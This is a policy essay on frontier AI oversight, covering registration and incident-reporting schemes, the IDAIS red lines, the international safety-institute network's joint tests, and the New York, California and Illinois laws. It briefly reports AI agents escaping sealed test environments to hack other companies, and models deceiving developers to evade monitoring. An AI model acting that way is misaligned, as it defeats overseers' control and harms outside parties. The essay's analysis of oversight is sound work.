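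Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive two further kinds of information. One concerns risks: the results of safety tests, accidents, near misses, and signs of abilities such as deception or help with weapons. The other concerns precautions, such as technical safeguards, security standards and the screening of staff and customers. In cybersecurity, for example, a developer would tell only the government which data centres and software it used for training, but would tell all three groups about a theft of model parameters or evidence that a model could find and exploit software flaws.

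A developer would receive reports only if it contributed its own. To strengthen this incentive, Kolt and colleagues suggest that each company pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. Rivals and experts could receive reports with the company's name removed, while trusted government bodies would see the name. The experts would also advise officials on what to ask for, since a government may not employ anyone who knows, for example, which laboratory skills matter most for making a virus.

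The line between the groups is hard to draw because methods for making a model behave as intended are a safety measure but can also make it a better product. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this and do not offer a precise rule. A more serious worry is that test results showing how a model can help make a pathogen would reach competitors and academics. McKernon and colleagues class such results as hazardous and would restrict them to approved officials. Kolt and colleagues would require the experts to have strong information security, but each additional recipient would still increase the risk of a leak.

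Kolt and colleagues also warn that some companies may test their models less if the law makes them disclose the results, because a bad result could hurt their reputation or help someone sue them. This could weaken the register's evaluations entry, which relies on that testing. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability arising from what they report, as some environmental and financial rules already do.

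### Two designs with the power to stop a release

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a much stricter scheme, modelled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would have to approve any model planned to use more than 10^26 operations, once before training and again before deployment.

To start training, the developer would submit the model's design, a timetable, its security measures and a forecast of the model's abilities at set points during training. The agency would compare the forecast with test results as training progressed. It could order a pause if a model matched the best in the world a third of the way through training and looked likely to improve much further. Meanwhile, the agency and the developer would agree on the requirements for release and the tests for meeting them. Officials would have full access to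 the finished model and repeat a sample of the tests. A certificate would then list the permitted uses, and any other use would be illegal.

This covers internal use, for which the agency could set separate requirements. Enforcing them would be hard, since a company could copy a model after a supervised training run and secretly let its engineers use it. *Certified Safe* recommends protecting whistleblowers, and cites the Volkswagen employee who defied his supervisors to tell regulators that the company was cheating on emissions tests. But because training itself needs approval, the agency would at least know that the model existed, unlike a registrar who hears of a model only when its developer is ready to release it.

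The hardest part of the scheme is deciding what must be proved about a model. Aviation rules are exact. For example, a twin-engine airliner that has reached 400 feet on take-off must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%. Regulators can write such rules because they have decades of experience with aircraft and crashes. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, and *Certified Safe* lists writing a complete set of requirements and proving that a model meets them among its deepest unsolved problems.

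The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), a U.S. Senate bill, proposed a design between the two. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced the bill on 19 December 2024 with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and accessible to users in the United States, if they were general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear science or cybersecurity.

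Before deploying such a model, a company would have to run an evaluation designed by the Office, send in the results and give written notice. The evaluation would measure how much more a person could do with the model than without it. This addresses the objection that chatbots often repeat what anyone can find on Wikipedia, because a model that added nothing would pass.

The Office could then open a review, which it had to finish within 90 days of accepting the notice. It could prohibit deployment if the company had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. It had to declare and explain any prohibition within five days of the review. The company could ask for a second review, again lasting up to 90 days, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who had 90 days to decide. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model faced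 up to ten years in prison. Other breaches carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

The bill also covered suppliers of computing power. Owners of data centres capable of 10^20 operations a second would have to report the centres' locations, as under Biden's executive order. McKernon and colleagues thought this information too risky to collect. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud services would have to check the identity of foreign customers and where they meant to use the product.

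But the bill set no waiting period. It banned only the deployment of models that the Office had already prohibited, so a company could file its notice and release the model the same day unless the Secretary added a timetable by regulation. A prohibition 90 days later would have almost no effect on an open model. The review also did not cover internal use, because the bill defined deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. Congress had no time to fix these gaps before its term ended on 3 January 2025 and the bill lapsed.

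### Cost, leaks and outdated entries

Opponents of registration argue that paperwork slows companies down and falls hardest on small ones. McKernon and colleagues reply that their form mostly collects existing information, and that developers would describe only the most capable model in each family. That burden is small compared with the $100 million or more that the largest models cost to train by 2024, but a university group that builds a biological model with 10^23 operations may have no compliance staff.

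Approval costs both sides far more. S. 5616 authorised $50 million for its Office. The FDA spent $4.6 billion on the safety of medical products in 2024, though it oversees tens of thousands of them. The aviation agency's certification service employs more than 1,400 people. Approval also takes time. According to *Certified Safe*, no developer's lead lasts longer than a year, so a review of several months could use up much of it.

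The second objection is that a register would gather every developer's secrets in one place. McKernon and colleagues answer by limiting how much detail the register holds and how many people can read it. The description of a model's architecture should let an expert tell it from similar models but not rebuild it. As in the 2023 proposal, the parameters would stay with the developer. These limits protect trade secrets fairly well but do less for safety, because the evaluations entry would still describe successful attacks on safeguards, which criminals would want. Kolt and colleagues suggest letting developers send the most dangerous findings to only some government bodies. Officials could apply the same idea to a register by storing the evaluations entry separately.

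Finally, to keep entries from going out of date, McKernon and colleagues would have developers confirm or correct them twice a year. They thought the Commerce Department's proposed quarterly reports would burden companies without adding much, while yearly updates would leave officials with old information. But the rule for new versions has a gap. They acknowledge that later training can change a model greatly with little extra compute, so a much-improved version could stay under the 20% limit and appear in the register only as a new name. Their limit based on dangerous abilities should catch it, but they concede that reliable tests for such abilities do not yet exist.

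The thresholds also become outdated. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. At the faster rate, a developer could match a 2024 model of 10^26 operations two years later with an eighth of the compute, and would no longer meet the first test. McKernon and colleagues would therefore revise the thresholds continually. According to *Certified Safe*, however, an agency that must examine each model will want to raise a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper and more companies cross it. A register can keep its thresholds low because adding an entry takes far less work than approving a model.

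## September 2024 to 2025: a plan for cooperating authorities, and the network of safety institutes

A national register covers the developers within a government's reach. An accident with a foreign model could still do damage at home, and under a purely national scheme the foreign authority has no duty to warn other countries. In September 2024 the Chinese and Western scientists of IDAIS, whose first statement had called for mandatory registration, met in Venice and proposed a way to link national authorities. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) uses the economists' term for something, such as clean air, that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. Each country is therefore tempted to leave the cost to others.

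IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists about thirty signatories. Most worked in China, the United States, Canada, Britain or Singapore. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Gillian Hadfield and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had proposed a national register in 2023, also signed, as did a researcher from Anthropic and the chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. No government signed, though the head of Singapore's AI safety institute did.

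### From national authorities to an international body

Under the plan, each state would first set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks on its own territory. An international body would bring these authorities together, and they would commit to model registration, disclosure by developers, incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans. A tripwire usually means a level of capability or an event, agreed in advance, that triggers a set response, though the statement does not define the term. The contingency plan sets out that response and who carries it out.

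A 2026 test illustrates how these parts could work together. In April, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Under the Venice plan, authorities could have agreed beforehand to treat this ability as a tripwire. The home authority would have learned of the model through registration and received the developer's own test results through disclosure. Once the model completed the exercise, the contingency plan might have required the developer to limit access and the authority to warn its counterparts abroad. Incident reports would cover dangers that tests had missed.

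The international body would start by making sure states adopted a minimum set of measures, including registration. Later it could set standards and help enforce them, for instance by making access to markets depend on compliance. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a meeting in Beijing that March, had been more specific. It proposed an international audit of each country's rules, with access to global markets depending on the result. It also proposed that developers register both models and large training runs, so that an authority would know of a system before it was finished.

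Market access is a sensible lever because it gives governments whose companies want to export a commercial reason to regulate. But it works only if large markets take part, and the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, are best able to rely on domestic customers. It also does nothing about models that a company uses only internally or that a state builds for its army, because those models aren't sold.

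### Safety cases and early-warning thresholds

Developers would have to demonstrate to their national authority that their models would not cross certain red lines. The Beijing statement had listed five. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. No system should seek undue power or give substantial help to anyone designing weapons of mass destruction. No system should be able to consistently mislead its developers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

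A model that has crossed a red line may already be doing harm, so the Venice statement adds early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model may be close to crossing one. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would have enough access to the developer's staff, systems and records to check its claims. States could also require outside experts to approve the safety case before further training or release, which amounts to licensing for the most capable models. After release, automated checks would test whether the assumptions in the safety case still held, and would shut the model down if someone ran it in conditions it was not designed for.

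The main difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to write such a safety case. The statement acknowledges that testing gives only a coarse picture of a model, and that the science needed to control advanced systems does not exist. On a strict reading, the rule would therefore stop every model above the thresholds until that science existed. Some signatories might accept this, but a government that expected its rivals to continue probably would not. On a looser reading, each authority would decide for itself how much proof was enough, and national standards could diverge.

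That would undermine another part of the plan, mutual recognition, in which one country's authority accepts the safety assurances that another has approved. Mutual recognition would let a developer prepare one safety case instead of one for each market, and let small countries rely on the work of larger ones. But developers would have a reason to file with the most lenient authority, unless countries had first agreed on what counts as adequate proof.

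### What the statement leaves undecided

The Venice statement does not specify who would belong to the international body, how its members would vote or who would pay for it. It proposes funds for research on safety and verification, which would grow to a significant fraction of world spending on AI research and development, but this money is not for running the body. The statement also does not set the thresholds or specify whether an authority would pass a developer's confidential filing to its counterparts.

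The most serious omission concerns verification. The signatories hoped that states would eventually be able to check one another's declarations of large training runs, using independent audits, software that records what happened, or mechanisms built into AI chips. They did not specify who would do the checking, or what would happen if a state refused an inspection. Some of this vagueness was probably necessary for Chinese and Western scientists to agree, and the statement presents the body only as an initial mechanism. IDAIS met in Shanghai in July 2025 and again called for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The question was still open in autumn 2026, when there was a new call for an international monitoring body.

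### The network that governments built

Governments were already building a more modest form of cooperation when the scientists met in Venice. Britain and the United States had announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two countries agreed in April 2024 to develop common testing methods, run at least one joint test and share information as far as national laws and contracts allowed. A month later, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU endorsed a plan for a wider network. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists steps they might take, including sharing information about models' capabilities and risks and monitoring safety incidents.

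The membership changed before the network first met. Germany and Italy had endorsed the Seoul statement, but in September the US government named Kenya as the final founding member instead, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The other members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted the absence of China, which had attended Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park a year earlier. Chinese scientists had also helped to write the Venice statement.

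The network launched in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes its members as technical organisations and sets four priorities: research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Each is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member has to share anything. The mission statement omits incident monitoring, which the Seoul statement had mentioned. The launch also brought more than $11 million from governments and foundations, according to a fact sheet from NIST (2024), the American standards agency that houses the US institute. The money was for research on synthetic content, such as faked images, rather than on weapons or loss of control.

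The network therefore resembles the Venice plan's international body only in bringing officials together to agree on methods. It does not require its members to register models or report incidents, it has no agreed tripwires or emergency plan, and it cannot penalise anyone. The network's first joint test supports one possible defence, which is that common methods have to come first because mutual recognition cannot work if two countries test the same model and get different results.

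### Three joint tests

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose parameters anyone can download. They used old public tests that measure general ability rather than danger, to compare their methods. On a set of primary-school maths problems, the American team scored the model at 96.4%, the British team at 94.8% and the Singaporean team at 89.9%. The institutes shared their code, read the model's answers together, and found that the differences came from how each team's software extracted the final answer and how long it let the model reason. After the teams corrected this, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

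The results of the second test were harder to reconcile. It used reading questions, some of which have no answer, to see whether the model would invent one. The American team scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. This time the teams had instructed the model differently, and the Americans had put extra work into getting its best performance. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* treats none of the three scores as the right one, since the proper amount of such work depends on the purpose of the test. But if three authorities had agreed on a tripwire at 80 points, the same model would have triggered it in the United States and not in Britain or Singapore.

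In the next exercise, which Singapore, Japan and Britain led and published in February 2025, members translated questions about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards into ten languages and put them to two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another AI model graded the answers. Its grades looked similar across languages, but human reviewers disagreed with them in several, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. An authority that relied on automatic grading could therefore miss a weakness that speakers of those languages would find. In a separate part of the exercise, on cyberattacks, members agreed on their instructions to the model beforehand and spent less time reconciling results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025)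 warns against treating the results as a judgement on whether either model was safe to release.

The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest. It tested agents, models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with best results of about 99% in the earlier conversational tests. The institutes caution that the models and topics differed and that the dataset was small, so the drop only suggests that agents may be harder to make safe. AI graders disagreed with human reviewers in roughly a quarter of cases and were usually more lenient.

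Britain led the other half, on cyberattacks. The agents had run into faults in the test environment in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* acknowledges that such faults may have made the models look less capable than they were. Underestimating capabilities is especially dangerous for a system of tripwires, because a broken test could let a dangerous model pass.

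These exercises made the institutes better at testing, but they produced no shared assessment of a particular frontier model. The first two used models that anyone could download. The third also included closed models, but the institutes did not name any of those they tested. The list of participants in the third exercise does not include the United States.

### New names and missions

By then the British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names. On 14 February 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The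 minister responsible, Peter Kyle, insisted that the institute's work would not change. That seems broadly right for frontier models, since the institute kept testing them for dangerous abilities.

The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into CAISI, complaining that governments had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". CAISI would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements, and would also assess AI systems from rival countries. In its statement announcing the change, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2025) also gave CAISI the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This task conflicts with the Venice plan, in which an international body would help enforce common rules by restricting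 access to markets. An American company denied access for failing to meet those rules could have expected CAISI to take its side.

In December 2025, members meeting in San Diego renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The narrower name accurately describes what they had been doing together. Britain became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States remained a member and hosted the meeting. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

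In February 2026 the network's members published principles on which they broadly agreed, for example that testers should state the purpose of a test and describe it well enough for others to repeat. They had not yet settled what testers should share with others, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Openness about methods helps other testers, but it can also help people reproduce a dangerous ability. By July the network had finished its first guidance document. The Canadian institute also published a paper on the question, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. It argues that testers should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive details, such as test data on biological weapons or ways around a model's safeguards. This helps testers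 decide what to publish, but it does not commit any government to sharing the withheld details with another government.

### Who can compel disclosure, and who shares findings

The network's mission statement gives members no power over developers, so any such power has to come from a member's own laws. The European Commission is the clearest example of a member with this power, since it can demand information from developers. Its AI Office also ran some of the cyber tests in the network's third joint testing exercise, according to the Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

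Britain's institute and CAISI depend on agreements with companies. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations". Japan's institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025 to exchange information about how companies test models for dangerous abilities, according to Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025). A company that agrees to such an exchange can decide how much to reveal.

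Some members have shared findings about models before their release, but the documented cases involve only Britain and the United States. In 2024 the British institute tested a nearly finished version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave the results to its American counterpart. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post that quotes Anthropic's account, suggests that the testers probably had only shallow access, in which case they could have missed abilities that users would later find. According to NIST, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of the model later that year and then OpenAI's o1, running separate but complementary tests on o1 and giving OpenAI their findings before it released the model.

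These exchanges came close to the cooperation that the Venice signatories wanted, but lacked its legal force. The agreement between the two institutes makes sharing subject to contracts, so a developer that lends a model to one institute can limit what that institute passes to the other. In February 2025, a British minister promised that the institute would share its research with allies, but did not specify whether this included confidential findings about individual models (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The network's published documents describe no exchange of such findings among all ten members.

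By September 2026 even the British and American arrangement was in doubt. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models. Later that month, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US authorities had examined them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Kelly relayed that a senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies".

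The security argument for a short delay is reasonable, since a model that can find software flaws could expose American systems if it leaked. But OpenAI and Anthropic released their new models on 22 September, so a British test after an American review might have come too late to affect the release. The Trump administration then reversed the request, according to an 11 October newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers were again free to give the British institute early access.

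## 2025 and 2026: American states begin to register developers

CAISI tests American models only with their developers' consent, and after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, no federal rule required developers to report training runs. Three states have since passed their own laws. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, a week after Trump signed an order meant to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315, which drew on the two earlier laws, as KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) explains.

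California had first tried a stricter bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024. It would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent disasters, and would have let the attorney general sue for damages if they did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A group of experts he had convened then recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, and in July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow their advice (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). SB 53 lets the largest developers decide how to manage catastrophic risks, but requires them to publish their decisions. In early 2026 New York's legislature replaced the whole text of the RAISE Act with one close to California's, and included a register that California lacks.

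### Who registers in New York, and what they file

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires only large frontier developers to register. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates. A company can therefore come under the act before it finishes its first frontier model. The compute figure includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer. The act exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, though a company that sells its model across the United States will almost certainly meet that condition.

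From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a "disclosure statement" and paid its share of the costs. This is registration rather than licensing, because the act doesn't require officials to judge the model and gives them no grounds for refusing a complete and truthful statement.

The disclosure statement is mostly about who owns the company. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the code that creates the register, requires:

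- the company's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its main office and of each office in New York;
- for a privately held company, everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did so in the preceding five years;
- for a publicly traded company, anyone who owns 50% or more, which will often be nobody;
- three people whom officials can contact with questions.

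A company must renew its statement every two years, or earlier if the information changes materially or the company transfers ownership of "the frontier model". The last condition is odd because nothing on this list identifies a model. The state will publish the names of the companies that have filed, but not their contact details.

Registered companies pay for the office that supervises them, in "pro rata" shares that the act leaves the state to calculate. A company that fails to file, or does not correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing. Not complying for a year would cost about $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if a large developer fails to send or publish a required document, fails to report an incident, misleads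 the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own safety framework. A disclosure statement is arguably a required document, in which case a developer that refused to register could face both penalties. The EU's fines can be far larger. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion, a hundred times New York's maximum for a repeated violation.

### What counts as an incident

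Every frontier developer, including those below the revenue limit, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend it later. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The act's own penalties apply only to large developers, so it sets none for a smaller company that misses the deadline.

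The act defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the act limits that term to dangers, such as help with a weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack, that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. The only kind of incident that requires no victim is one in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

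If criminals stole a frontier model in January and first hurt someone with it in June, the developer would have nothing to report under this definition until June, although a warning would be most useful in January. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) recounts several cases in 2026 in which AI agents got out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. If an agent did this again without injuring anyone or causing damage on a catastrophic scale, its developer would probably have to tell New York only if the model had also deceived the developer. Kolt and colleagues had wanted developers to report near misses, from which a regulator can learn before anybody is hurt, but New York's law mostly omits them.

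Incident reports are exempt from New York's public-records law, even if the state passes them to another government body. The exemption also covers the summaries that large developers must send, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. (The amending bill cites the wrong section of the act for these summaries, but the intention is clear.) The exemption doesn't mention disclosure statements, so the ordinary public-records rules presumably apply to them. From 2028 the state must give the governor and legislative leaders an anonymised, aggregated annual report on incidents. With so few companies to cover, the report may have to be quite vague to keep them anonymous.

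### DIGIT and the attorney general's unit

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the register. It is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. DIGIT opened the registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

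A handful of staff can keep a register of perhaps ten companies, but reading the companies' quarterly risk summaries critically is harder, because someone has to notice what a developer has left out. The act does not expressly empower DIGIT to test a model or inspect a laboratory. DIGIT must review the incident reports that developers send, and it may choose to share them with other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that other states could receive the reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

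DIGIT's most important power may be writing rules. The act lets it decide the form of the disclosure statement and require "all the information" it wants there. It can also consider further reporting duties that would serve safety and transparency, such as details of what a company did after an incident. DIGIT could therefore try to make developers list their models, including internal ones, with the training compute of each. A developer might argue in court that such a rule goes beyond what the legislature intended, but the state would have a reasonable case based on the act's wording.

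DIGIT can also accept a federal reporting standard in place of New York's 72-hour rule if the standard is at least substantially equivalent. Developers that used the federal standard would have to send New York a copy of each report when they filed it. This would prevent duplicate paperwork, but it would not protect the law if Congress preempted state rules altogether.

The attorney general, Letitia James, will bring the larger cases. On 17 November she announced a unit for AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET), led by Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office. The unit, which was still hiring, will also investigate potential harms from AI, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). In September James's office had pointed technology workers to a portal where they can report dangerous and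 possibly illegal AI development. New York may well be most likely to discover a false filing through an employee's tip, since officials have little else to compare the filing with.

### California and Illinois

The laws of New York and California are mostly the same in substance. Large developers in both states must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must publish a report with each new model they deploy. The laws differ in who receives the private filings, how quickly, and how large the penalty for a breach can be.

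| | New York: RAISE Act | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
| Register | Yes, with a public list of large developers | No |
| Recipient of reports | DIGIT | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline for incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
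| Compulsory independent audit | No | No |
| Highest penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million for each violation |

A developer reporting the same incident to both states would have to notify New York within three days, possibly before it knew what had gone wrong. California allows two weeks, so its report would come later and probably be fuller. Neither deadline is clearly better, since an early report is more useful when officials can still respond to an emergency, but an investigation needs more time.

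Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). It too relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports, but it also requires independent audits, which makes its checks the strongest of the three laws. Other states may benefit from those audits. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, so three states could in effect set national policy. However, if auditors only compare a company with its own framework, a company that promises little will pass easily.

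### The argument for regulating companies

New York's choice to list companies has a theoretical defence. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in July 2025, Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should single out large developers by their size or spending, rather than models by the compute used to train them. Ball had joined the White House's science office by the time the paper was published.

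They argue, in part, that thresholds based on training compute miss capable models. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and its threshold of 10^26 operations, OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, along with o1-mini, a far smaller version that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also begins to cover companies far from the frontier, and their filings take up the time of a regulator that has few experts.

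Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that anyone can define training compute well enough for a statute. The definition would have to specify whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy. It would also have to cover models that keep learning while customers use them, where the compute that serves those customers might count as training. A model above the threshold might discover a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. A legislature could settle these questions, but different states might settle them differently, and companies would have a reason to stay just under the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit training runs just to find out which companies the law covered.

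Ball and Ramakrishnan think companies are easier to regulate than individual models. American law has long regulated banks and insurers as companies because their products change quickly. They suggest a trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development, which they expect would cover five to ten American firms. Such a law could also address risks that don't come from any single model, such as carelessness with secret training methods or an employee who sabotages safety systems.

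This is a persuasive argument about whom a law should cover. A company's annual spending is easier to establish than the compute behind one model, and a laboratory that spends billions of dollars can hardly hide it. But spending is an imperfect measure too. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that automated research could make powerful models much cheaper to train, which would weaken a compute threshold. It would also weaken a spending threshold, because a small company could then build something dangerous on a modest budget.

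The argument also does not support a register that contains only company details. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law triggered by a company's size may include duties about particular models. A regulator could use spending to decide which companies must register, and then require them to list their models.

New York took only part of their advice. Its definition still depends on 10^26 operations, so it keeps the problems of counting them. It also adds a revenue test, whereas they had suggested a test based on spending. A laboratory that raises billions from investors but sells almost nothing would not have to register, however advanced its models. It would have to report incidents, but would not have to send New York quarterly summaries or publish a safety framework.

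### What New York will not learn from its list

The disclosure statement does not include the number of models a company has, the compute used to train them, or whether a new training run has begun. A company that runs a single public chatbot could therefore file the same kind of statement as one with five unreleased models writing its code. Hadfield and colleagues wanted governments to know who was training the most powerful models and how. New York will know who is training them, at least among the richest companies.

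The quarterly summaries give the state some information about internal models, but the duty is to summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that rarely tests its internal systems can truthfully send very little. Officials could compare a thin summary with the company's published framework, which must describe how it manages these risks, and ask about any difference.

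Absence from the list is also hard to interpret. A missing company may not have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, may have too little revenue or no business in New York, or may be breaking the law. This will be hardest to determine for little-known companies, since officials are unlikely to overlook OpenAI or Anthropic.

The list still has practical uses. DIGIT can use it to check which companies must send a summary each quarter and notice when one is missing. Officials can also use it to find a named person to call in an emergency. Ownership details could help the state notice if a foreign investor bought a large stake in a private laboratory, which would otherwise be hard to see.

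### SB 53's first year

California's law has been in force for almost a year and offers the first evidence of how this approach works in practice, but that evidence is thin, partly because the law keeps some reports confidential. Anyone can read the frameworks and model reports that developers publish, but incident reports and summaries of internal risk go to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. The first anonymised account of incidents is not due until 2027. Outsiders therefore cannot compare what companies have told the state with what happened inside them.

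Publication alone has some value. New York's legislature found in 2026 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information. A legal duty makes it riskier to abandon such a promise, because a company that breaks its own framework can be fined. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The pace of change is a good reason not to write the details of safety testing into a statute, but a weaker reason to leave out audits, since an auditor can check a company against its current framework without rules that anticipate the technology.

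The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues also supports SB 53 as a first step, but describes much unfinished work. A year after the law passed, California still had to decide which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the information they receive about incidents. Some of the people who worked on the report have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in these decisions. Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who served on the advisory group, at OpenAI.

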